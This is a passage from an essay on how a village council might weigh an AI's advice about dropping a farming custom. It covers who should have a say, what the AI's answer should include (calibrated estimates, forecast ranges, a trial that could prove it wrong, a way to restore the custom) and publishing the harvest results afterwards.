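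The people who would suffer from a mistake should have the most say, which here means the families who farm the land, including those too poor or too young to sit on the council. The elders should have a vote and a chance to explain themselves, but not a veto. A national government should step in mainly when a custom injures people who can't refuse it, or when what one village does harms others.

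The AI can make the decision much easier if it gives the council more than a verdict. It should supply

- its estimate of the chance that the custom is functional, and how often it has missed functions in tests on similar customs, or a plain statement that nobody has tested it;
- what it searched, and which possible functions it considered;
- who would lose most if it is wrong, and how soon they would notice;
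- a range for the effect on something the village can measure, such as the next three harvests;
- a trial that could prove it wrong, with a result that would make the village stop;
- what the village must preserve in order to bring the custom back.

The range may be the most useful part of the AI's answer. Vivalt found that wider ranges went with larger errors, so a wide range is a reason for caution. If the AI expects the harvest to change by between −1% and +4%, the council can run a short trial without much worry. If the range is −25% to +6%, the council should start with a few fields and make sure the village has enough grain in store.

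The council should tell the AI about the soil, the pests, the neighbours' sowing dates and what the elders do on the ridge, because models tended to forecast studies better when they had longer descriptions of them. Before the trial starts, it should write down the AI's forecast and the model's version. After the harvest, it should publish the result, even if it is embarrassing, so that the next village has better evidence.
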